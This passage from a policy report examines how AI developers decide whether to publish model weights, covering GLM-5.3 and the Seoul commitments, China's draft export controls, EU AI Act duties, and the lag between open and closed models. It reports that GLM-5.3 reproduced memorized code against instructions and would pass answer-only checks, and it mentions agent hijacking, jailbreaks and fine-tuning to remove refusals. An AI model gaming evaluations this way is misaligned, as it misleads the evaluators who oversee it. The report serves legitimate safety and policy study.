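This could inflate scores on any test built on public code, probably including CyberGym, where Z.ai claimed its narrow win over Mythos 5. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the ranking may hold even if the scores are too high. Anthropic's model can't have recalled the browser flaws that Anthropic reported, since nobody had published them.

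### GLM-5.3 against the Seoul promises

IT之家 repeats Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a widely used index of general ability and belongs in the same range as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That claim would make it difficult for Z.ai to argue that the commitments never covered GLM-5.3 because they apply only to models that match the most advanced ones.

| Promise | Z.ai's record |
|---|---|
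| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | None by June 2026 |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | The model card gives scores but no limit |
| Assess the model before deployment | Hacking tests by launch, then two weeks with partners |
| Take account of how well safeguards hold up | Z.ai admitted that two of three layers would disappear |
| Withhold the model if the risk stays above the threshold | Impossible to check without a threshold |
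| Keep monitoring and add safeguards as needed | Possible on Z.ai's servers, not on downloaded copies |
| Report publicly | Hacking scores, but no results from the two weeks in the card |

Z.ai did best on the promises that require work and worst on those that would restrict its choices. The most serious gap is the lack of a threshold for withholding a model. Suppose Z.ai had written in July that it would not publish a model that scored above 50% on ExploitBench unless its trained refusals survived a determined attack. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, so the partners could have used their two weeks to test whether its refusals met that condition. Without a threshold, the delay postponed publication but set no condition for it.

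### What researchers could learn from an open model

Irregular's work also shows why open weights are useful. Its researchers noticed the remembered code by running the official release and reading transcripts of how the model reached its answers. They then told GLM-5.3 explicitly not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so anyway and got the right answers, so a test that checked only the answers would have counted those runs as successes. Irregular treats this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by breaking the rules of the task.

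Other teams can now check this finding on the same weights without asking Z.ai's permission. But if testers had found the behavior during the two-week delay, Z.ai could have tried to correct it before anyone downloaded the model.

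## What Chinese authorities say about publishing weights

The Chinese government has not set criteria for releasing model weights, which leaves Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai with more need for their own. Its binding AI rules mostly cover services offered to people in China, and its advice on open-source AI describes risks but includes no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish. In October 2026, the government proposed export controls that would require a licence to publish the weights of a top model, but the licence would be automatic.

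| Document | Binding? | Effect on weights published abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services (July 2023) | Yes | None |
| Industry safety commitments (December 2024) | No | One line on open-source projects |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's risk framework (July 2025) | No | Thresholds that developers may adopt |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | No | A description of the risks |
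| Registration before export (since 16 October 2026) | Yes | Applies to listed technologies |
| Revised export catalogue (draft, October 2026) | Not until the ministries adopt it | Automatic licence for restricted models |

### Rules for services in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released the Interim Measures in July 2023. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* ranks them as the country's most important rules in this area. A company whose public chatbot could sway opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Much of the review concerns what the chatbot says, including about politics. The measures exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in China, so they don't cover a company that posts weights for programmers in Germany.

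The content rules still affect those weights indirectly, because most developers offer the same model in China and train it to comply. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that some of the resulting political restrictions remain in the published weights. But a model that avoids every forbidden political topic can still write working exploits.

Chinese courts could give developers another reason to take care. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court Opinion that takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so anyone harmed has to show that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers should take more care as their systems become more autonomous. A court might find it careless to publish a dangerous model without testing it. Such a ruling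 would help define a release criterion, but it would come only after the harm and would probably help only victims who can sue in China.

### Advice and promises

The government's clearest statement about the dangers of open weights is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework warns that a flaw in an open model has a wider impact because others build on the model, and that the flaw is harder to repair. It also warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. These warnings are accurate, and they show that Chinese officials had heard the main arguments a year before GLM-5.3. However, the framework is only guidance, and it doesn't set a test result above which a developer should keep its weights private.

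The commitments of December 2024 came from an industry alliance. Seventeen companies signed them at first, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The signatories promised safety measures for open-source projects, but the commitments don't make publication depend on a particular result. They evidently did not delay DeepSeek's R1, which came out a month later.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, went further in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which a model should not cross. These lines are much closer to a release criterion. The open-weight framework that Concordia AI later wrote with Z.ai has similar zones. However, no law requires companies to use either framework.

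### The July talks and Xi's speech

In the summer of 2026 the government began to consider restricting foreign access to advanced models. Reuters reported on 7 July that officials had met AI companies to discuss possible limits. According to a summary by the risk consultancy RANE (2026), the limits could cover both closed and open weights, and officials also discussed making it a national security offence to steal or leak a company's model technology. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described options ranging from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, with nothing yet decided.

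Hacking was probably one of the reasons. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compared the talks to the controls that the US had briefly placed on Anthropic's models in June because of their hacking ability. (FDD is a hawkish Washington think tank, so its account of Beijing's motives deserves some caution.)

Ten days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". His next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster therefore disagrees with some observers who took the quoted line as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk. Webster also traces the phrase about open source to a 2017 plan, written before large language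 models existed. On this reading, which seems right, Xi backed both openness and control without choosing between them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on schedule ten days after the speech.

### What the October draft bans and restricts

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export catalogue. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export under any circumstances, and restricted ones, which they need permission to export.

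荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, goes through the technical limits in detail. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, give the two entries on hacking.

| | Proposed ban | Proposed restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Models, by training data | Those trained on China's "core data" | Those trained on "important data" |
| Models, by size or ability | None | At least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten |
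| Agents | High-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Agents that pass any of several tests, such as reliably planning 20 or more subtasks |
| Hacking | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted search for software flaws |

A model needs to meet only one of the three conditions in the second row. Chan (2026) points out in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, although the ministries named no models.

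These limits work better as a list of valuable technology than as a measure of danger. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had the best hacking score of any open-weight model in Mistral's October comparison, but its 552 billion parameters are little more than a quarter of the limit. The restrictions might still cover it because of its ranking or training compute. However, a model leaves the top ten when others overtake it, even if it is still just as able to attack a hospital. The commerce ministry also says it will take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced, in answers reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). That is reasonable if the aim is to protect a lead over competitors, but not if it is to protect the public.

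The ban on malicious code technology is the entry most clearly about safety. It covers a tool built to produce computer viruses, but it is less clear whether it covers a general model that is very good at writing exploits, such as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. If it did, it would forbid publishing some of the best Chinese models. Nothing in the ministry's answers suggests that the ministry intends this, and the separate conditions for large models would make little sense if it did.

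### Does a public download count as an export?

Under the draft, publishing a restricted model's weights would be an export, but the commerce ministry lists open-sourcing among the exports that qualify for automatic licences and other simplified procedures. It describes these as "即报即出", roughly "report it and it can go". The controls would not cover anything that developers or researchers have already made public, for instance by open-sourcing it or describing it in an academic paper. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between models that are already open and future ones, which would get the automatic licence.

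Suppose a Chinese company has a new model with 2.5 trillion parameters and wants to offer it to a bank in Indonesia:

| How the bank gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Not an export of model technology |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| On the bank's own servers, under a private contract | Export that needs a licence |
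| From a public download page | Export with an automatic licence, then outside the controls |

The last two rows are an odd combination. The company might need officials' permission to install the model for one bank, but it could publish the weights for everyone, including that bank, with hardly any review. The bank could then install the model freely. A developer refused a private licence would therefore have a reason to publish, which is riskier for the public because a private customer is at least identifiable.

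The API exemption makes sense on safety grounds, because a host can monitor its users. It also suits a government that wants to keep technology in the country while companies sell access to it. However, a lawyer who took part in the discussions on the draft confirmed to 玉渊谭天, a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that companies could not export prohibited technologies at all (*“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, 2026). Presumably they could not get around the ban by open-sourcing them.

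Whether the controls apply could also depend on the meaning of "open source". Moonshot and Alibaba released their largest models under custom licences that limit some businesses, and many people would not call those licences open source. 荣 assumes that the controls would not apply to either company's published models anyway. They would apply to Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is also above the size limit, because Baidu has kept it closed.

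### Registration since October

One part of the package took effect immediately: until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must register first, according to the official notice published in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). Companies must register when they transfer ownership abroad, license Chinese technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control. The ministry can add other situations by notice. A weight release fits the licensing category fairly well, because it comes with a licence for users everywhere.

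On 22 October 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered. English coverage made this sound like permission. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes the post as saying that the two companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". In the weaker Chinese wording, they completed the registration formalities and then the open-sourcing and overseas licensing, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone approved the models. The post doesn't name the models, and neither company had answered Reuters' request for comment.

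On the registration form, exporters mainly give basic information about themselves and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. These details are useful for a sale to one foreign company but less useful for a weight release, which anyone anywhere can download, usually for free. The notice doesn't list safety test results among the main items, so officials can learn that a release is coming without learning whether it is dangerous. Each company also decides for itself whether its technology is covered.

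The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. By early December there was no public sign that the ministries had adopted the revised catalogue, so the bans and licences were still proposals, while the duty to register remained in force. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the comment period. It had filtered hacking material out of the model's training, which the draft did not require.

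### Public safety and national advantage

The commerce ministry gives a public safety reason for the controls. It warns that if "non-state actors or malicious entities" got hold of AI tools for malicious code, they could threaten China and humanity, and it says it wants AI to stay under human control. Some American developers keep their weights private because of the same worries.

Other accounts put more weight on national advantage. Analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say the catalogue needs regular updates partly to stop core technology from leaving the country. 荣 sees the start of a phase in which "technology sovereignty" comes first, and traces it partly to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and agreed to sell itself to Meta for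 at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was off. The registration categories closely match this kind of deal.

Neither reason explains the exemption for open source. If the government mainly wanted to keep dangerous tools from criminals, it would regulate open weights most strictly, because criminals can download them. It would also be unlikely to let companies give away core technology if its main aim were to keep that technology from American competitors. The exemption makes more sense if officials see the spread of Chinese models as an advantage in itself. Webster lists several benefits they might have in mind, including goodwill abroad, more business for Chinese cloud companies, and pressure on the high prices that American developers charge.

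玉渊谭天 also argues for openness on safety grounds. Training a top model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so open weights let research institutes and governments around the world look for dangers themselves. Irregular's work on GLM-5.3 showed that this is true, but the argument, like Mistral's similar one, supports early access for testers more than publication for everyone.

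### A coming closure, or a power in reserve?

The pessimistic reading is that Chinese open-weight releases are coming to an end. In July officials discussed keeping the best models in China, and three months later they proposed a legal tool that could do it. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* had reported that the measures might go into the next revision of the export catalogue, which is roughly what happened. Once publishing a top model requires an export licence, the government could stop such releases by making the licence harder to get. Alibaba had kept most of its flagships closed long before the draft, so its decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed, a day after the comment period ended, is not necessarily an early sign of this.

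Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow of models but isn't doing so now. The evidence so far favours this reading. The draft rules make it easier to open-source a model than to install it privately abroad, companies have kept publishing large models, and officials consulted leading developers before writing the rules.

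Webster also concludes that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped any of these releases. That inference may be too strong, because officials may have weighed the risk and accepted it, or nobody may have assessed the models before they came out. Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests could change the government's mind, but that dissidents using open models worry it less because it already monitors the Chinese internet so closely.

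A reserve power to refuse a licence is useful only before the weights are published, so officials would need to know what a model can do while its developer still has the only copy. They could require test results as a condition of the automatic licence, including results for a version modified to no longer refuse requests, and they could state what score would lead them to refuse the licence.

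## What EU law asks of open-weight providers

The European Union already requires some developers to assess a model's dangers before releasing it. Its AI Act covers both open-weight and hosted models, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission enforces those rules through its AI Office and has been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2026. But the strictest duties apply mainly to models trained with a lot of computing power, and some of the open-weight models that are best at hacking may fall below the computing threshold.

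A developer's duties depend on three questions:

| Question | Consequence of a yes |
|---|---|
| Is it a general-purpose model on the EU market? | The developer must document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| Is it under a free and open-source licence, with public weights? | The first two duties fall away |
| Does it carry systemic risk? | All the duties apply again, and the developer must also assess and reduce severe risks |

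### A free download counts as being on the market

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. That is a low bar. A standard estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses to process that token. The smallest Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion parameters. If Alibaba trained it on the 36 trillion tokens it reported for the Qwen3 family, training took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, just over the 10^23 threshold.

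The European Commission's earlier question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), explains that the law also covers providers outside the EU and that a model can be on the market even if it is free. Offering a model for download counts, as does offering it through an API. A Chinese developer that posts weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download, including in Europe, is therefore a provider under the Act. Z.ai would find this especially hard to dispute for GLM-5.2, which it advertised as having "no regional limits".

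Developers have extra time to make older models comply. The deadline is 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, including DeepSeek's R1, the first Qwen3 models and Kimi K2.

This extension could also help xAI. The Commission dates a model from when it first became available in the EU, including through an API. xAI published Grok 2's weights in late August 2025, after the rules took effect, but had offered the model to users a year earlier. If those users included Europeans, xAI probably has until 2027 to comply. The same would be true of Grok 3, so if xAI published that model's weights now, it would still have eight months before the duties applied.

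### Which licences are free enough

The exemption described on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The Commission's FAQ adds that the licence must allow all this "without monetisation".

| Licence | Main condition | Free enough? |
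|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek R1, GLM-5.2) | Keep the copyright notice | Yes |
| Apache 2.0 (Mistral Large 3, most open Qwen models) | Keep the notices and mark changed files | Yes |
| Grok 2 licence | No use in training other general-purpose models | Almost certainly not |
| Mistral's modified MIT | No rights for companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue | Almost certainly not |
| Kimi K3 licence | Large sellers of model access need a separate agreement | Probably not |

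The Grok 2 licence fails because it forbids an important use of the model. Mistral's fails because large companies have to negotiate for rights that an open-source licence would give them automatically. (The $20 million figure comes from the version for Devstral 2. Medium 3.5 has a licence of the same type, and a similar revenue limit would have the same effect.)

Moonshot has a slightly better case for K3, since most people can use the model without asking permission. But the test concerns what the licence allows, and K3's licence bars some companies from commercial use until they reach a deal with Moonshot. K2's licence only required very large users to display the model's name, which is much closer to the usual open-source requirement to give credit.

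GLM-5.2, released under the MIT licence, qualified for the exemption. GLM-5.3 probably doesn't, because Z.ai requires the largest hosts to pass a security review before hosting it. On a strict reading, adding this safeguard means more paperwork for Z.ai. The Commission could be lenient about a condition meant to improve safety, but this one depends on a company's revenue and lets Z.ai decide what the review covers.

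The exemption only affects paperwork, though. An exempt developer doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, including its evaluation results, or prepare documentation for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't need a representative there either. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. None of these duties requires a developer to find out whether its model can help someone make a weapon. Only developers of models with systemic risk have to do that, whatever the licence.

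### Working out the training compute

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, has 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the threshold. R1's reasoning training cost about $294,000, compared with the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3. If a dollar bought the same amount of computing both times, the reasoning training adds about 5%, bringing the total to 3.5 × 10^24.

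V3 is below the training-compute threshold partly because of its design. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token. If it used them all, the same training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the threshold. An article on Huxiu wrongly told Chinese readers that leading models with 70 billion parameters or more must meet the full systemic-risk duties whether or not they are open source. V3 has nearly ten times that many parameters and is still below the threshold.

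For 2026, Z.ai published both of the figures needed for GLM-5, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has a known number of active parameters:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) | 95 billion | 36 trillion, if the same as Qwen3 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

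The Qwen figure relies on a guess about the amount of training data, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on that guess. Qwen3.8-Max would exceed the Act's threshold if it was trained on more than 17.5 trillion tokens, about half of what Alibaba used for Qwen3 in 2025. Alibaba has therefore very likely published the weights of a model that the Act presumes to carry systemic risk. Mistral Large 4 is probably close to the threshold or over it.

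A developer whose model crosses the threshold, or who learns that it will, has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can then argue that the model should not count, for instance because it is less capable than the most advanced ones. This could especially help developers of open-weight models. Mistral, for example, could point out that Large 4 is well behind the best closed models as a coding agent. The Seoul commitments have a similar gap, since they also define the models they cover by comparison with the most advanced ones, but under the Act the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

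### Designating a model below the line

GLM-5.3 could fall below the threshold for the presumption, even though CAISI ranked it in September as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. At 753 billion parameters, it is about the same size as GLM-5. If it also has 40 billion active parameters, as GLM-5 does, it would need the equivalent of about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations. Z.ai may have used that many once all the later training is included, but it may well not have.

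The Commission can deal with this by designating a model as carrying systemic risk despite its lower compute. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of business users in the EU. Z.ai has supplied some of this evidence itself by comparing GLM-5.3 with leading closed models.

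Designation would probably come too late to affect a model's first release. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing the model. A developer below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission in advance, so officials might first learn of a model's hacking scores from its launch post. They would then have to check the evidence and give the company a chance to respond while people downloaded the weights. Designation could still affect the next GLM model, and it would require Z.ai to report incidents involving GLM-5.3 and keep assessing its risks.

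The Commission could close much of the gap by also considering what models can do. It must already adjust the compute threshold when technology changes. A lower threshold would catch more models, but it would also burden many harmless ones, because compute measures how much training a model had and is a poor guide to what the training was for. Moonshot and Z.ai both made models far better at writing exploits by training an existing base further, and most of that improvement could happen without adding much to total compute. Asking developers to notify the Commission when a model passes a set score on a hacking or biology test would be more precise.

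### People who modify a model

Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model usually takes on no duties as a provider. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data.

For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the original training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. Training V3 on 300 million tokens, the amount of hostile fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*, would take about 7 × 10^19, roughly 16,000 times less. A person who removes a model's refusals and publishes the modified model is therefore far below the limit.

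The rule is sensible for a hospital or a small company that adapts a model to its own work. It also means regulators can't rely on modifiers to preserve a model's safeguards, so the original developer has to consider before publication what others could do to the model. Criminal law still applies to a modifier who helps someone carry out a cyberattack, but the police have to identify the modifier to enforce it.

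### What the Code requires before release

The Act itself describes the systemic-risk duties only briefly. Developers have to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The voluntary Code of Practice turns this into a procedure, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out in the chapter on safety and security:

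1. The developer adopts a safety framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies the severe risks and tests the model for them.
3. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
4. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, or holds the model back.
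5. It gives the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes what would make the justification fail.

This is close to the release criterion that the six developers have mostly not published. A company that follows the procedure has to decide what level of danger is unacceptable before it knows how much money the model will make.

The procedure has two weaknesses. Companies set their own tiers, so one could choose a limit that its models are unlikely to reach for years. The AI Office can question the choice, but the Code sets no numerical limits. The public may also never see the tiers, because a company has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. So Mistral could be following the whole procedure without outsiders knowing.

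If Large 4 is above the threshold, the timetable would have been roughly as follows. Mistral opened the preview on 6 October 2026, and API access counts as being on the market, so Mistral would have had to finalise its framework by 22 September and submit its report by 6 October. The AI Office can allow 15 more working days for the full report if it receives an interim one first. That would have moved the deadline to 27 October, the date on which Mistral originally planned to publish the weights.

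Mistral kept training the model during those three weeks. Under the Code, a developer that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its safety case has to finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version. Large 4's coding score rose so much in that time that Mistral probably needed a new assessment.

### How the Code treats public weights

The Code has no separate limit for open-weight models, but several of its provisions make it harder to publish a dangerous one. Safeguards must hold up against fine-tuning attacks and suit the model's "release and distribution strategy", a phrase that later appeared in xAI's framework. The safety margin must allow for people bypassing or disabling safeguards. Developers must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full ability.

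For a developer like DeepSeek, this would change which test results matter. R1 resisted most jailbreaks with DeepSeek's filter but few without it. The result with the filter is relevant to the hosted model, but a developer couldn't reasonably use it to justify publishing the weights.

The Code's examples of safeguards also include keeping the weights private at first. Z.ai did this for two weeks in 2026, and Mistral for about three. The developer would have to reassess the model before publishing the weights if publication undermined the original case for its safety, for example because that case relied on monitoring or account bans. The wording leaves some room for a company to claim that its first assessment already covered publication.

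Some duties work poorly for downloaded models. A developer must report a serious cyberattack involving its model within five days of learning that the model was involved. A company that has published the weights may never find out, in which case the deadline never starts.

Under the Code, the duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. The duty also does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model people can already download. Strong security for such a model would achieve little, because thieves can get a better one for free.

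Deciding what counts as inferior is difficult because a closed model might be worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro at coding but better at biology, and the commitment doesn't specify how to compare them. The safest reading is that the model must be worse at every dangerous capability. Open-weight releases also affect other companies, because each time the best downloadable model improves, more closed models can become exempt from the protection requirement. A developer whose model is exactly as capable as the best open-weight one still has to protect it.

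This relief covers only security. A weaker model with systemic risk still needs a risk assessment, although the Code reduces some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The developer of such a model doesn't have to give outside evaluators the same access, for instance. This is a legal form of the marginal-risk argument, but it usefully requires the developer to justify the comparison to the AI Office.

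### Who has signed

Mistral signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included no Chinese developers. Huxiu later reported that Chinese model makers were also absent from a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026.

A company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties, but it has to show the Commission in some other way that it meets them, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. Signing mainly makes compliance easier to demonstrate. In the first year, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, so Large 4 came out under full enforcement.

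The Chinese developers' position is more uncertain. If Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is above the threshold, the company should have notified the Commission, appointed a representative in the EU and assessed the model's severe risks before August. It may have done so privately, but it had published no safety framework by June, and its public statements about the model do not show that it did this work.

### Enforcement since August 2026

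The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques* gives the most detail about the questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect these models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their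 training data.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients of these requests, and it isn't publicly known whether any of them develops open-weight models. Mistral and Meta, which both publish weights, did not immediately answer Euractiv's questions, and neither did Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The copyright requests went to more than 30 recipients, probably including at least one company that publishes weights. It is harder to guess whether the safety requests did, because Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers with which it was already in close contact.

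The safety questions also seem designed for hosted models, since theft and monitoring matter much less once the weights are public. It would be more useful to ask Moonshot or Z.ai what result would have made them keep the weights private.

The later steps that became public mostly concerned American companies with hosted models. On 11 September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked the EU to follow up these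 requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims about compute, because the strictest duties depend on what companies report about themselves.

Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but they can't tell from the weights how many tokens the developer trained it on. A company that reported 9 × 10^24 operations when it had used 1.2 × 10^25 would be difficult to catch without its records.

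### Fines and bans after the weights are public

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. For Alibaba, whose group revenue is more than $130 billion a year, 3% is about $4 billion. For a start-up with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, which a company with rich investors might be willing to pay for a successful launch.

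A fine can influence a developer's next release, though it doesn't remove existing copies of a model. It works best on companies with offices or paying customers in Europe. Mistral is based there, and Alibaba has large European customers, including Siemens, which has built Qwen models into its industrial software, according to Huxiu. A developer with neither could ignore a fine more easily, and the Commission might struggle to collect it.

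The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as the European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out. These measures would affect different users very differently:

| User of the model | Likely effect of a withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Customer of the developer's own API in the EU | Loses access |
| Customer of another cloud company | May lose access if the host cooperates |
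| European bank running its own copy | Can keep running it, but may stop for legal reasons |
| Person who has not yet downloaded the weights | Has to find an unofficial copy |
| Criminal with a downloaded copy | None |

A ban would therefore reduce lawful use far more than misuse. It could also hurt defenders, who would have to give up a tool that attackers still had. A ban would still be worthwhile in some cases, such as when a model had a hidden fault that endangered its own users, as in the tests where attackers hijacked agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528. The users at risk would be organizations such as banks and hospitals, which would probably obey a recall.

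When the danger is deliberate misuse, the Commission has to act before the weights are published. It has a reasonable chance of doing so for models above the compute threshold, because developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be while the model is still in training. The Commission could then ask for the safety framework, run its own tests and object to the release while the developer still has the only copy of the weights. This work would need skilled testers who are available at short notice, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that critics already fault the Commission for the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

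Under draft procedural rules from October, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine for a bad release, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This is useful for published weights because a copy downloaded in 2026 could still cause harm in 2030.

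## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Withholding a dangerous model's weights keeps its abilities out of public hands only until another developer releases the weights of an equally capable model. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore determines how long everyone else has to prepare, and if it were only two weeks, withholding the weights would achieve almost nothing. Current estimates of the lag range from about two to seven months, depending on the tests, the date and what counts as catching up.

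These gaps are measured against the best closed models, so they don't show how much an open-weight developer would delay a capability by withholding a model. That depends on the developer's nearest open rival. On Moonshot's own exploit test, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash already scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so withholding K3.1 Pro would not have delayed that ability.

### Counting the months

The usual calculation is simple:

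gap = date an open-weight model reaches a score − date a closed model first reached it

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten K3.1 Pro, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

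The 64-day and 93-day figures are both correct but measure different things. Moonshot took 64 days to catch up with Fable 5.1. By December, 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached the level of the best open-weight model. This second gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. On release day, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December, 175.

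Epoch AI smooths out these jumps by calculating the gap for every day in a period and taking the average, which was four months for January to May 2026. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled them many times and counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it won at least 5% of the comparisons. When it instead required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the same data gave an average of six months.

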